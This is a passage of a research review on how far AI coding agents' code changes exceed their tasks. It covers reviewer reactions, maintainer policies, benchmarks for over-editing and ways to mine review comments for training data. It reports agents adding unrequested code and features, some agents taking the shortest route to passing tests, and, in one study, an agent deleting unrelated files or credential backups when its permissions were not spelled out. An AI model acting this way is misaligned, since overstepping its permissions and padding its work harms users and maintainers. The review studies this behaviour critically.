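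Reviewers' dislike of long diffs is only one possible reason for this pattern. *AgenticFlict* (2026), a study of merge conflicts in agent pull requests, links larger changes to a higher rate of conflicts, which can delay a merge whatever the reviewer thinks. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that characteristics of the submitter were the strongest predictors of merging for both human and agent pull requests. If trusted developers tend to send smaller changes, some of the advantage of small changes is due to who submits them rather than their size.

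Many merged agent pull requests may have had no reviewer. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7% of those in its sample were merged within six minutes of opening, while those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. When a developer has an agent write a quick fix and merges it straight away, the fix counts toward the success rate of small changes even though nobody else has judged its size.

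### Drive-by edits, and edits that reviewers request

There is much less evidence on drive-by changes. The mixed pull request in the JPacman experiment combined two substantial pieces of work, and Kudrjavets and colleagues counted lines without considering their purpose. Neither study shows how reviewers respond to a correct ten-line fix that also renames a variable elsewhere in the file. A fairly simple experiment could test this by giving some reviewers the fix alone and others the fix with the extra edit.

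Dias and colleagues come closest when they write that the people who integrate changes will typically reject a commit that mixes reformatting with a bug fix, because they have to take all of it or none. They take this claim from earlier work and didn't measure it themselves, but it agrees with the kernel developers' warning about fixes mixed with reformatting.

Reviewers appear to be more relaxed about refactoring, which was common in the human patches that Tian and colleagues examined. But a merged patch doesn't show why the reviewer let the refactoring through. The reviewer may have welcomed it, overlooked it or decided it wasn't worth another round of comments. An agent should treat these cases differently, because an edit that one reviewer overlooked may irritate the next.

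Reviewers sometimes widen a change themselves. Farrag analysed 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests in 2,034 GitHub repositories and found that 6.5% of them named existing code outside the change. In one case, an agent had edited documentation, and the reviewer suggested giving more prominence to a different function in a file the pull request didn't touch. The true share is probably higher, because Farrag's software missed many such references.

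In a sample of these comments that language models labeled and humans partly checked, 68% of the confirmed references on agent pull requests told the contributor to look at, reuse, follow or update the item mentioned. Across agent and human pull requests, 10.9% of the files outside the change that reviewers named had become part of it by the end, which is 11.7 times the rate for other files in the same folders.

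Farrag cautions that this doesn't prove the comment caused the edit. Even so, some merged changes are presumably broader than the original task because a reviewer asked for more. Training an agent on the final diff alone would show it the extra edits without the request that justified them.

### How volume has changed maintainers' patience

All the human studies above predate the surge in agent contributions, and some maintainers now review differently. Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that open pull requests at Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for running database queries, rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

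Lamb used to feel that everyone who opened a pull request deserved a review, because writing a pull request took effort and was a sign that the author cared about the project. Most of the new submissions seemed to come from short prompts, with little or no human checking, and reading them took far more work than producing them. Lamb could not keep up and found this demoralising.

The project responded with several new rules. Contributors without write access may have only three open pull requests, not counting drafts. Maintainers turn away submissions from agents that work without meaningful human oversight. They are also quicker to close pull requests from prolific authors who ignore review comments or reply with unedited agent output. Automated tests now run on the contributor's own GitHub allowance, because the queue for the project's machines sometimes exceeded seven hours.

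None of these rules is explicitly about scope, but the limit on open pull requests affects it. The limit encourages contributors to decide which of their changes matter most, as Lamb wants, but it also discourages splitting. Someone with four unrelated fixes has to hold one back or combine two of them into a tangled change. Lamb doesn't say how contributors have reacted. The kernel developers' advice to post no more than about 15 patches at once also discourages splitting, but much less. An agent working on DataFusion would do better to drop its least valuable fix than to pack everything into three pull requests.

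Lamb also now requests revisions far more often on the changes that do get attention, even when someone else has approved them. One pull request contained long, obscure comments. After Lamb asked the author to read them and put them in their own words, the diff shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 by the time the project merged it, and its tests made the change in behaviour easy to see. These examples show that a reviewer who insists can get a far smaller diff, but Lamb picked them as successes, so they don't show what usually happens.

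Maintainers can also lose patience with small patches. Several contributors sent DataFusion one-off fixes for particular kinds of nested query, and each fix introduced bugs that gave wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting these fixes and started work on a general design. An agent could have written any of those patches without making a single unrelated edit and still have made the program worse.

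De Icaza (2026) is more welcoming of AI-written changes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*. De Icaza estimates that about 80% of pull requests to SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, now involve AI. Early AI-written fixes tended to cover up symptoms, but over the past year they have mostly been close to the right solution. De Icaza treats each fix as evidence that a real user ran into a real problem, even if the code needs more work.

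De Icaza runs two AI reviewers over a contributor's patch before reading it line by line. He then passes on their findings, or finishes the work himself if the author has disappeared. His complaint is that many agents still take the shortest route to a passing test without considering the rest of the library, which is nearly the opposite of over-editing. A reviewer with that concern may want a larger change than the agent proposed.

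Both posts are maintainers' accounts of their own projects, and people with strong feelings are more likely to write them. Still, they suggest that the same untidy pull request could get a patient review at SwiftTerm but be closed quickly at DataFusion. De Icaza has enough time, and enough help from AI tools, to repair a flawed patch, while Lamb was overwhelmed by submissions that seemed to have taken little effort.

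Some projects may reject even a tidy pull request if AI helped write it. De Icaza sent the game engine Godot a small bug fix, already tested in production, and disclosed the AI's help. Godot's maintainers rejected the fix under their rules on AI contributions, and de Icaza's team now keeps dozens of other improvements in its own copy of the code.

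## Measuring how far agents' changes exceed the task

To measure how far a change exceeds its task, researchers need to know how much change the task required. Human patches are an unreliable guide because many also contain refactoring or unrelated improvements. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by breaking working programs in known ways, so that the smallest repair was to undo the damage. Other researchers have compared agents with developers on real projects, and their results seem to conflict.

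### A benchmark with known repairs

Zhu and colleagues took 400 problems from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks with reference solutions and tests. They altered each reference function by introducing one or two small faults from a fixed list, such as changing `<` to `<=`, shifting a list index by one or replacing a call to `mean` with `median`. They kept a problem only if the altered function failed the original tests. Then they gave each model the task description and the faulty function, asked for a repair, and ran the tests again.

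The functions have about ten executable lines on average and 34 at most. Half of the minimal repairs change a single token (a name, number, operator or other basic piece of code), and none changes more than two lines. A model that returns a much longer function has therefore usually changed code it could have left alone.

The request ended with "Fix and complete my function". The functions were already complete, so this wording may have led models to add code. Every model received the same request, so the wording probably affects the overall amount of over-editing more than the models' ranking.

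### Excess edit distance

The main measure builds on Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Zhu and colleagues count tokens rather than characters, so the length of a variable's new name doesn't affect the distance. They remove comments and formatting, count the edits, and divide by the number of tokens in the longer function. The result, d, runs from 0 for identical functions to 1 for completely different ones.

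If C is the faulty function, G the minimal repair and M the model's answer, then:

excess edit distance = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose the faulty function has 50 tokens and the minimal repair replaces one of them. Then d(G, C) is 1/50, or 0.02. If a model instead returns an 80-token function that is 40 edits from the faulty one (for example, 30 insertions and 10 substitutions), d(M, C) is 40/80, or 0.50, because the edit count is divided by the length of the longer function. The excess is 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48. A model that made only the one-token repair would score 0.

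The score is a proportion, so the same addition raises it more in a short function than in a long one. A model that fixes the one-token fault and inserts ten extra tokens gets an excess of 0.16 in a 50-token function but only 0.05 in a 200-token one, although the reviewer has the same amount of new code to read. Comments don't count, so a model could add 20 lines of them without affecting its score.

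The researchers also recorded how much each repair added to the function's cognitive complexity, a score that rises with branches and nesting. This score can identify short edits that make the code harder to follow. The researchers calculated both measures only for repairs that passed the tests.

### Which models over-edit

Zhu and colleagues tested 50 model settings and found an average excess of 0.195. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered the average to 0.131. The table gives results without that instruction for ten models' reasoning versions, which work through a problem before answering.

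| Model | Tasks repaired | Average excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| GLM 5.1 | 87.5% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85.0% | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.30 | 1.02 |
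| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.39 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.44 | 3.83 |

The median function in the benchmark has 102 tokens. In a 100-token function that needs a one-token fix, Claude Opus 4.6's average is equivalent to inserting about six unneeded tokens, compared with about 43 for GPT-5.5 and about 80 for GPT-5.

A model can repair most faults and still over-edit, as GPT-5.5 did. Mistral Medium repaired nearly as many tasks (80.2%) with less than half the excess. Across all 50 settings, though, models that repaired more tasks tended to over-edit less. The four settings that repaired at least 90% of tasks, all versions of Claude Opus, had an average excess below 0.08, while all seven that repaired fewer than 75% were above 0.26. Rewriting more code probably gives a model more chances to break it, although some models may be worse at both.

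Excess varies widely around the averages. Five leading models produced 8,195 passing repairs on a larger set of faulty versions of the same functions. About a third were no larger than the minimal repair, while 6.5% had an excess of 0.5 or more.

On tasks that models solved both with and without reasoning, reasoning slightly reduced how far most models' changes exceeded the task, but not Claude Opus 4.7's. It also made GPT-5.5's repairs considerably more complex.

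Larger models did not always make smaller edits either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, larger models generally repaired more faults, but the average excess rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter model. On repository tasks, however, *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) reports that larger Claude configurations more often matched the scope of the reference solution, while successful runs with Qwen models frequently exceeded it.

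### What the extra code does

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 categorize the 530 repairs with the largest excess by what the models had added. A repair could belong to several categories. In 64.2% of the repairs, the model had added broad validation, checks or fallbacks. In 63.2%, it had solved the task again in its own way instead of patching the existing solution. It had added new features in 23.6% and backup resources or hard-coded data in 3.2%.

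One plotting function needed only the right number of samples and a corrected index, but DeepSeek V3.2 built a richer plot with scatter points, lines for the mean and standard deviation, a legend and a grid. In another function, a check wrongly rejected some numeric data. GPT-5.5 corrected the check but also added JSON parsing, handling for several kinds of input and new plot labels.

GPT-5.5 sorted the 530 repairs into categories, but it had also written 213 of them. Without those 213, the share with added checks falls to 53.0% and the share with a fresh solution rises to 69.7%. GPT-5.5 therefore added defensive checks more often than the other models did, and rewrote the solution less often. Four other models later labelled a sample of the repairs, and their labels mostly matched GPT-5.5's, except on whether a repair had changed the function's outputs or side effects.

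Models rewrite more code for some faults than for others. They repaired 87.4% of faults in slice boundaries, which select part of a list, but these repairs had an average excess of 0.353. The researchers suspect that a one-token error of this kind looks like a missing safety check, so the model treats the surrounding code as unreliable too. That would explain why models over-edit faults they can easily fix.

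### Whether developers agree with the measure

Zhu and colleagues had three developers, each with five to ten years of experience, compare 100 pairs of repairs. Both repairs in a pair fixed the same function and passed its tests, and the developers didn't know which models had written them. Where a majority had a preference, they found the repair with the lower excess easier to review in 94.8% of pairs and more faithful to the original code in 96.9%. They chose the repair that added less cognitive complexity in only 72.7% of pairs for ease of review and 69.2% for faithfulness.

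The developers were acquaintances of the researchers, but hiding the scores and model names should have limited any bias. The developers' answers are good evidence that people find the smaller of two repairs to a short function easier to review. They don't show how much larger a repair must be before a reviewer objects, or whether the same preference holds for changes across several files.

CodeBLEU, a widely used score for code similarity, could have given worse results because it gives credit for long runs of matching code. In two cases, o4-mini made the smaller patch but renamed nearby variables, while GPT-4.1 rewrote whole statements. CodeBLEU rated GPT-4.1's patches as more minimal.

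### Newer models on real projects

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tested patches for real issues by removing parts of them, because real issues have no planted fault to reverse. All three work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they studied GitHub's own command-line agent with 18 models. The models include Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and nearly all are newer than those in the function benchmark.

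The researchers took 7,660 patches that had passed their task's tests and split each one into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. They removed one block at a time and reran the tests. If a test failed, the block was needed. In their illustrative example, an agent fixes a date function that raises an error on empty input. Its patch has four blocks: the fix, a type check, a debugging message and a renamed variable. Only removing the fix makes the test fail, so one block in four is needed.

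They scored developers' patches for the same tasks the same way. On SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real Python issues that METR also used, an average of 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% for developers. By this test, 11 of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers. Three left more, all of them Gemini Flash models.

A block can matter even if no test depends on it, so the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol write small programs that called the changed code with various inputs. They ran these programs on the agent's full patch, on the same patch without the block, and on the developer's patch. The comparison between agents and developers depends on how the researchers used the results.

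| A block counts as needed if removing it... | Developers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| makes a task test fail | 86.4% | 88.7% |
| makes a task test fail, or loses behaviour that the developer's patch also has | 97.0% | 92.5% |
| makes a task test fail, or changes behaviour in any way | 97.0% | 97.8% |

The second standard favours developers. If removing a block from a developer's patch changes the program's behaviour, the block counts as needed because the lost behaviour was part of that patch. A block from an agent's patch that affects behaviour counts as needed only if the developer made the same choice. The third standard is lenient towards both, because even an unwanted feature counts as needed if it does something. None of these standards can establish whether agents exceed their tasks more than developers do.

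Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81% of the issues, but Gemini left an average of 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task, compared with 0.34 for Claude. Across all 18 models, how many issues a model solved was not clearly related to how much unneeded code it left.

The researchers further examined 3,559 of the unneeded blocks in agents' patches and found that 89% changed what the program did, for instance by raising or suppressing an error on inputs similar to those in the issue. In 45% of cases, removing the block made the program behave like the developer's version, so the agent had probably added behaviour that nobody requested.

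Agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks while making what they presented as the fix. Only 154 came from steps in which an agent was exploring the code, reproducing the bug or testing an idea, so leftover debugging code explains few of them. This fits the function benchmark, where models added safety checks and new solutions as part of their repairs.

The block test is less suited to catching rewrites. If a model replaces one faulty line with 60 new ones in a continuous block, removing the block brings back the bug, so all 60 lines count as needed. Excess edit distance would be high for the same patch. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest share of needed code of any model, while older OpenAI models had some of the largest excesses in the function benchmark. OpenAI may have reduced over-editing since then, but the two measures are too different to confirm this.

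### Refactoring by agents and people

Part of the excess is refactoring. In the patches that Tian and colleagues compared, refactoring was more common in human patches (36.72%) than in agents' (21.43%). Human patches averaged 1.75 refactorings each, and agents' averaged 0.66. However, many of the agent patches failed to resolve the issue, and an agent that gives up early or edits the wrong place may have fewer chances to refactor.

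In 25.5% of comparisons between patches for the same issue, the human refactored and the agent did not. In 10.7%, only the agent refactored, restructuring code that the developer had left alone. People most often extracted part of a method into a new one, whereas agents more often gave a name to part of an expression.

The researchers also report 73 kinds of refactoring in 3,691 agent patches and 46 kinds in 128 human patches. The larger set would contain more kinds even if agents and people had identical habits.

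The agent software around a model also affects how often its patches contain refactoring. With the same 12 models, 25.9% of patches from the agent SWE-agent contained refactoring, compared with 14.7% from another agent, OpenHands. Tian and colleagues suggest that the agents' designs explain the difference. A measurement of over-editing therefore applies to a model in a particular agent and may change if the model is run in a different one.

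Changes to methods accounted for most of the link between refactoring and code that doesn't compile. Removals, such as deleting an unused parameter, were associated with better results. One issue required adding a three-parameter version of a method while keeping the existing two-parameter one. The agent instead added the third parameter to the existing method. Other code still needed the two-parameter version, so the program didn't compile.

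The detection tool counted this as refactoring, but the agent was attempting the task and got it wrong. Some of the association between refactoring and failed builds may therefore come from bad fixes that look like refactoring.

For one step of a repair tool, Tian and colleagues had two language models judge whether each of the agents' refactorings was necessary. DeepSeek V3.2 considered 46% of them unnecessary, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%. The researchers did not have the models assess human refactorings, so it's unclear whether people would have made a smaller share of unnecessary ones.

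On GitHub, agents refactor more often than in these experiments. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) found refactoring in 39% of 14,998 commits by agents in Java projects. Refactoring was the purpose of some of these commits. To separate them from commits with tangled refactoring, the researchers searched the commit messages for words that announce refactoring. Over a third of the 51,412 refactorings were in commits whose messages had no such words.

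This probably understates the amount of tangled refactoring, because the list of words includes any that begin with "fix", "add" or "chang". A commit labelled "Fix date parsing" would therefore count as announcing its refactoring. OpenAI's Codex made 89% of the commits, so the figures mostly describe one product.

Horikawa and colleagues cite another study in which agents refactored more often than humans, 24.9% of the time compared with 14.9%. Tian and colleagues found the reverse, but both results can be true. Developers on GitHub can ask an agent to refactor, and may well hand over tidying they don't want to do themselves, so the 24.9% figure is weak evidence of how often agents refactor when nobody has asked them to.

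### Why comparisons of size disagree

Depending on the study, agents' changes are more than twice as large as developers', about the same size, or smaller.

The largest figure comes from Goel and colleagues, who found that the median model on SWE-bench Verified changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. They cite Luo and colleagues, who also found that successful agent patches contained about twice as many changes. But the 2.33 ratio includes agents' tests and not developers' tests, which SWE-bench stores separately from the patches used for comparison. Outside test files, the ratio falls to 1.09. For code alone, without documentation, comments or configuration, it is 0.86.

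Reviewers at projects such as Google and Rails would want many of those tests. To see whether the tests were any good, the researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code. The agents' new tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files. A limit on total lines could therefore discourage agents from writing useful tests while leaving unneeded code in place.

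*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests with 5,081 merged human ones and found the opposite, that the human ones tended to be larger. In a random pair of one agent and one human pull request, the chance that the human one touched more files was 45 percentage points higher than the chance that it touched fewer. For changed lines, the gap was 32 points.

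The study didn't match the two groups by project, so the difference may partly reflect which projects people use agents on. It also added up the lines changed in every commit, so a line rewritten three times during review counts three times. This makes a pull request with a long history look larger than its final diff.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) matched agent and human pull requests more closely. It compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones, drawing equal numbers from the same stages of the same Python projects. The gap in changed lines shrank to 2 points and was not statistically significant. Agents still touched slightly fewer files, with a gap of 7 points.

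This overall result combines agents that differ widely. Claude Code's pull requests tended to have more changed lines than the human ones, by 29 points, and so did Devin's, by 27. GitHub Copilot's tended to have fewer, by 17 points, as did Codex's, by 10. A study's overall result therefore depends on which agents supplied most of its data.

The agents were also doing different jobs. Documentation, dependency updates and tests were the most common tasks in the agent pull requests that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected, and a typical documentation fix is smaller than a typical feature. Both GitHub studies also compared the sizes of merged pull requests only. Larger agent pull requests are less likely to be merged, so leaving out the rejected ones makes agents' work look smaller than what reviewers receive.

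Comparing pull requests on GitHub can show what kinds of agent changes maintainers merge. To find out whether an agent exceeded its task, researchers need to compare patches for the same task and separate code from tests.

### What the measures miss

A fault can have several correct repairs, even when researchers planted it. Zhu and colleagues had one person audit 100 of the large repairs. The auditor judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits and 17 were valid alternative fixes, while the other four were unclear. If these proportions hold more widely, about one in six repairs with a high excess is a reasonable solution that differs from the expected one. That error is tolerable in averages over hundreds of tasks, but a maintainer who rejected individual patches for high excess would turn away some good ones.

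A new feature has no known smallest change, because two good programmers may design it differently. Removing code blocks to find unneeded ones still works to some extent. Goel and colleagues applied this method to DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks that are mostly features, and found that agents needed 79.7% of the code blocks they wrote, almost the same as developers (78.5%). Models that solved more of these tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. They may have been careless about scope, or the extra code may handle situations that the tests didn't cover.

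For features, *SlopCodeBench* (2026) instead compares agents' code with ordinary human code. In each of its 36 problems, an agent writes a program and then extends it repeatedly as the requirements change. Agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source projects, and its verbosity grew faster with each extension. The human projects were different programs, so the comparison can't measure how much of any particular change was unnecessary. It suggests, however, that small excesses accumulate when an agent keeps building on its own work.

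A patch can also be too small. Suppose a program crashes because a value is missing. An agent could add two lines that skip the calculation when this happens, and the test would pass, but the value would still be missing. Measured by size alone, this patch would score better than a longer one that fixed the cause of the missing value.

The block test can make the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that more than a third of the agent blocks that seemed unneeded when they ran the tests did something that the developer's patch also did. An agent that learned to delete everything the tests don't require would lose these parts of the fix.

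Removing one block at a time can also miss unneeded code. If an agent adds a pointless function and a call to it, deleting the function alone breaks the program, so the function appears to be needed. Only deleting both together would show that neither is needed.

Agents can exceed a task in ways that never appear in a diff. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured actions such as deleting unrelated files or wiping an old backup of login credentials during a harmless task. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the researchers removed only that statement. Similarly, a benchmark for the scope of code changes that tells the agent exactly which lines to leave alone would not show whether the agent can work out the limits for itself.

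Goel and colleagues checked their measure against where developers had made their changes. Of the agent code blocks their test marked as unneeded, 43% were outside every function the developer had touched. The test's marks predicted which blocks would be outside those functions far better than block size, which did no better than guessing. But location is an imperfect check, because an edit outside those functions may be welcome and one inside them may be unnecessary. The researchers have prepared 80 blocks for people to label as required or over-edited but have not yet collected the labels.

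## Extracting lessons about scope from review comments

When a reviewer asks an author to remove an unrelated edit, the request and the code before and after the revision could show a coding agent both the excess and its correction. But such requests are hard to collect in bulk because most review comments are about something else, and many ask the author to add code.

### From a comment to a training example

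Turning these requests into training data takes four steps:

1. Collect review comments along with the task, the code the reviewer saw and the author's next version.
2. Find the comments that object to an edit because it goes beyond the task.
3. Check that the revision removed the disputed edit and kept the rest.
4. Store the two versions as a preference pair, or rewrite the objection as a rule.

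Researchers have built most of these parts for other purposes, and each has its own difficulties.

Many datasets contain only inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of a diff. These datasets can miss complaints about a whole diff, which fit naturally in the general conversation below the pull request. The two complaints that Tian and colleagues quote, from celestia-core and balatro-rs, both appeared there.

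The collector also needs to know who wrote each comment. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that agents wrote 72.47% of the review comments on agent pull requests, in repositories where people and agents both contribute. Those comments give a language model's opinion of the change rather than a maintainer's. Account names don't identify every agent-written comment. Farrag excluded accounts marked as bots and still found that 2.3% of the remaining comments on agent pull requests were formatted like the output of an AI review tool.

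Comments that give an agent instructions are worth keeping because they can include instructions to make a change smaller. They make up 25.92% of human comments on agent pull requests. Farrag excluded comments addressed to an agent from the main analysis, which suited a study of what reviewers point to, but doing so here would lose useful material.

In the second step, a search for words such as "unrelated" or "out of scope" will find the obvious objections, but these words have other uses. A reviewer may call an old function "unnecessary" because the fix has made it redundant, and want the author to delete it too. Authors also use "out of scope" to turn down a reviewer's suggestion. A person or a language model therefore has to read each comment alongside the task it relates to.

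The third step is needed because a change that follows a comment may have another cause. Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, studied Kleene, an automated review system they run at the Japanese company GA technologies. Among 190 of Kleene's comments that had a recorded code change, 58 were about the same line as another such comment, so a single edit may have addressed both.

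A revision can also contain fixes for other comments, or changes the author pulled in from the main branch. It may be cleaner to take the first version, delete only the disputed edit and rerun the tests.

### The timeout fix, step by step

For the celestia-core change, the finished record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Raise the timeout of a flaky test |
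| Starting code | The test with its old timeout |
| Worse version | Longer timeout, plus defensive code around the test |
| Objection | Test code doesn't need defensive code; keep the change to the minimum |
| Better version | Longer timeout only |

Both versions contain the longer timeout, so the defensive code is the only difference that training can act on. If the agent had also renamed the test in its second attempt, the model might learn to rename tests. If it had removed everything, including the longer timeout, the change would be even smaller but wouldn't fix anything. Running the test once wouldn't reveal this, because a flaky test sometimes passes without a fix. Someone would have to check that the longer timeout is still there.

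Turning the objection into a rule is harder, because the reviewer gave both a reason about test code and an order about this change. At least three rules would fit:

- Don't add defensive code when raising a timeout.
- Don't add defensive code to tests.
- Keep every change to the absolute minimum.

The first rule would rarely apply. The second would be wrong for a test that has to check its own setup, and an agent that took the third literally might leave out the tests that Google and Rails expect. The comment alone doesn't show which rule the reviewer would endorse. Using a preference pair doesn't avoid the problem, since the model will generalise from it in a way nobody has written down.

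*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a loop for maintaining such rules. When developers accept a reviewer's comment, and it identifies a kind of mistake rather than a one-off typo, a new rule goes into the instruction file that the agent loads in every later session. Each rule has a record of the comment that prompted it, the reason for it and the code it covers. One rule, prompted by a comment about a missing security setting, covers only new internal web clients. A celestia-core rule could likewise cover only tests and link to the original comment in case someone later doubts the rule.

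Developers also write rules about scope before a bad review prompts them to. According to *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025), "small, single-purpose CLs" and "smallest possible code change" were common among the rules that users wrote for their agents. The second rule has the same weakness as the broadest celestia-core rule.

### What reviewers of agent code write about

Each objection produces one pair, so the method's value depends on how often reviewers object to scope. The large studies of review comments don't count this directly.

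In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) sorted 19,007 inline comments on agent pull requests into 12 themes. The comments came from AIDev, a large public collection of agents' work on GitHub. The biggest theme was features and whether the code works correctly (38.5% of comments), followed by refactoring and redundant code (14%), documentation (11.4%), style (10.3%) and requests to undo something (10%).

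None of the 12 themes is scope, although two probably contain scope objections. The "undo" theme includes requests to restore a file or revert an edit, and the refactoring theme includes remarks about unnecessary code. But a reviewer may want an edit undone because it is wrong, or may ask for refactoring that makes the diff longer. Other themes may also contain scope objections, so the two themes' combined 24% is not an estimate of how common such objections are.

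The labels are also approximate. A language model assigned them, and its labels matched a human's on 78.63% of 571 test comments. Haider and Zimmermann also don't mention removing comments by automated reviewers, so many of the opinions they counted may not come from humans. They recommend that developers of AI models reduce "agentic noise", meaning changes that don't contribute to the pull request's goal, but they didn't measure how often reviewers complain about it.

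Khelifi and colleagues, whose work Farrag cites, examined human interventions more broadly, including code that people changed themselves. People intervened in about 52% of agent pull requests and 84% of human ones. Guidance accounted for 58% of the human effort on agent pull requests, and much of it restricted what the agent did or enforced project conventions. Restricting an agent is close to enforcing scope, but the 58% also includes other kinds of guidance.

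Farrag's figure of 6.5% is for comments that name existing code outside the change. It doesn't measure how often reviewers object to scope, because a reviewer who objects to an unrelated edit usually points to code inside the diff, which Farrag's software was designed to ignore.

### Developers who turn down extra work

The closest thing to a count of scope objections comes from *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), in which Lin, Liang and colleagues analysed developers' replies to 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a popular AI review tool. Developers accepted 36.4% of the suggestions, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. Of the 17,500 rejections, 1,763 (10.0%) were mainly because the suggestion was out of scope.

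In one case, a developer was updating the part of a budgeting program that displays a budget's name. The pull request was one piece of a larger change that had been split up at a reviewer's request. CodeRabbit warned that some of the styling code might not work and suggested a different styling library. The developer replied, "This is beyond the scope of this PR."

In these cases, a developer refuses extra edits that the reviewer, CodeRabbit, suggested, rather than a reviewer objecting to extra edits that the developer made. They could still supply preference pairs, with the developer's existing code as the better version and the same code with CodeRabbit's suggestion applied as the worse one. CodeRabbit sometimes writes the suggestion out as code, so both versions may already exist.

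Some refusals that could teach an agent about scope are in other categories. In one case, CodeRabbit suggested adding error handling to a new function, and the developer answered that none was intended in a prototype. Lin and colleagues classed this as a deliberate design trade-off, the reason for 23.7% of rejections. But the suggestion resembles the defensive code in celestia-core, and an agent could learn much the same lesson from the refusal.

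Developers can accept a reviewer's suggestion without adding it to the current change. Lin and colleagues counted a suggestion as accepted if the developer opened a separate issue for it. An agent should likewise keep the fix for an unrelated bug out of its current change. If a trainer treated every accepted suggestion as an edit to make, the agent would learn to include such fixes.

The 10.0% figure has other limits. GPT-5.1 applied most of the labels, though it agreed substantially with the researchers on a sample. Developers replied to fewer than one in ten of CodeRabbit's inline comments, so they may have received the rest differently. Developers can also say "out of scope" as a polite way to avoid work that the change needs.

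Lin and colleagues also trained small language models to predict which suggestions developers would reject. The best reached an F1 score of 76%, compared with 64% for large models given only instructions. F1 combines the share of predicted rejections that were correct and the share of actual rejections that the model found. If the score refers only to rejections, always predicting rejection would score about 72% on data like this, so 76% would be a small improvement over that baseline. The researchers didn't report a separate score for suggestions outside a change's scope.

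### Systems that learn from past reviews

Most systems trained on review data learn to write comments. In *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to imitate human comments on code changes, then used reinforcement learning with two kinds of reward. One measured how close the model's comment was in meaning to the human reviewer's. For the other, a second model revised the code to follow the comment, and the reward depended on how well its revision matched the developer's.

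The CoRAL system could learn to object to unrelated edits if human reviewers had done so in its training data. But neither of its rewards gives scope special weight. If the human reviewer had overlooked an unnecessary edit, a comment that pointed it out would probably score badly on both.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) considered human comments too noisy to use in *Sphinx*. They had a language model state the purpose of a merged pull request, attempt the same change, and turn the differences between its attempt and the merged code into review comments. They trained a reviewer on 41,700 of these examples and rewarded it for covering a checklist drawn from the differences. They also penalised overlong reviews, but the penalty did not depend on the length of the code.

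This method could produce good lessons about scope. If the model's attempt included safety checks that the merged code didn't need, comparing the two could lead to a request to remove them. But Sphinx treats the merged code as correct, so if a developer had included an unrelated clean-up, the comparison could lead to a request to add it. The dataset also covers only changes to a single file, so it has no examples of changes that spread across a project.

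Neither team trained a model to write smaller changes. A reviewer model trained this way might help catch unnecessary changes, but the coding agent would still make them.

Kleene turns past comments into written rules instead. Asada and colleagues began with 3,579 review threads (a comment and any replies) from merged pull requests in 19 repositories. Language models first discarded threads that seemed too specific or not worth keeping. Another model then reviewed each change up to three times without seeing the human comment. If it raised the same point, the system dropped the thread, because the model didn't need a rule for it. Of the 974 threads with a recorded result, 627 were kept, and the company eventually put 544 rules into use.

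Applying the same test to scope objections could show whether a model detects unnecessary edits when it reviews a change, even if it tends to make them when writing one.

Developers ran Kleene on their own work before opening a pull request. Over 65 days, 464 of its rules had a chance to be useful. Kleene's reviewer cited 259 of them in a draft comment, and 94 led to a comment with a recorded code change. The researchers couldn't tell whether the uncited rules were irrelevant to the code or the reviewer had failed to look them up. They sorted the rules into correctness, testing, maintainability, design and operational concerns, so it is unknown how many dealt with scope.

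The rules often contained more than the reviewers had written. The researchers read 12 rules closely and found 56 clauses that Kleene had later cited as reasons for a comment. Only two were explicit in the original threads, 38 added conditions or steps to something a reviewer had written, and 16 had no source that the researchers could find.

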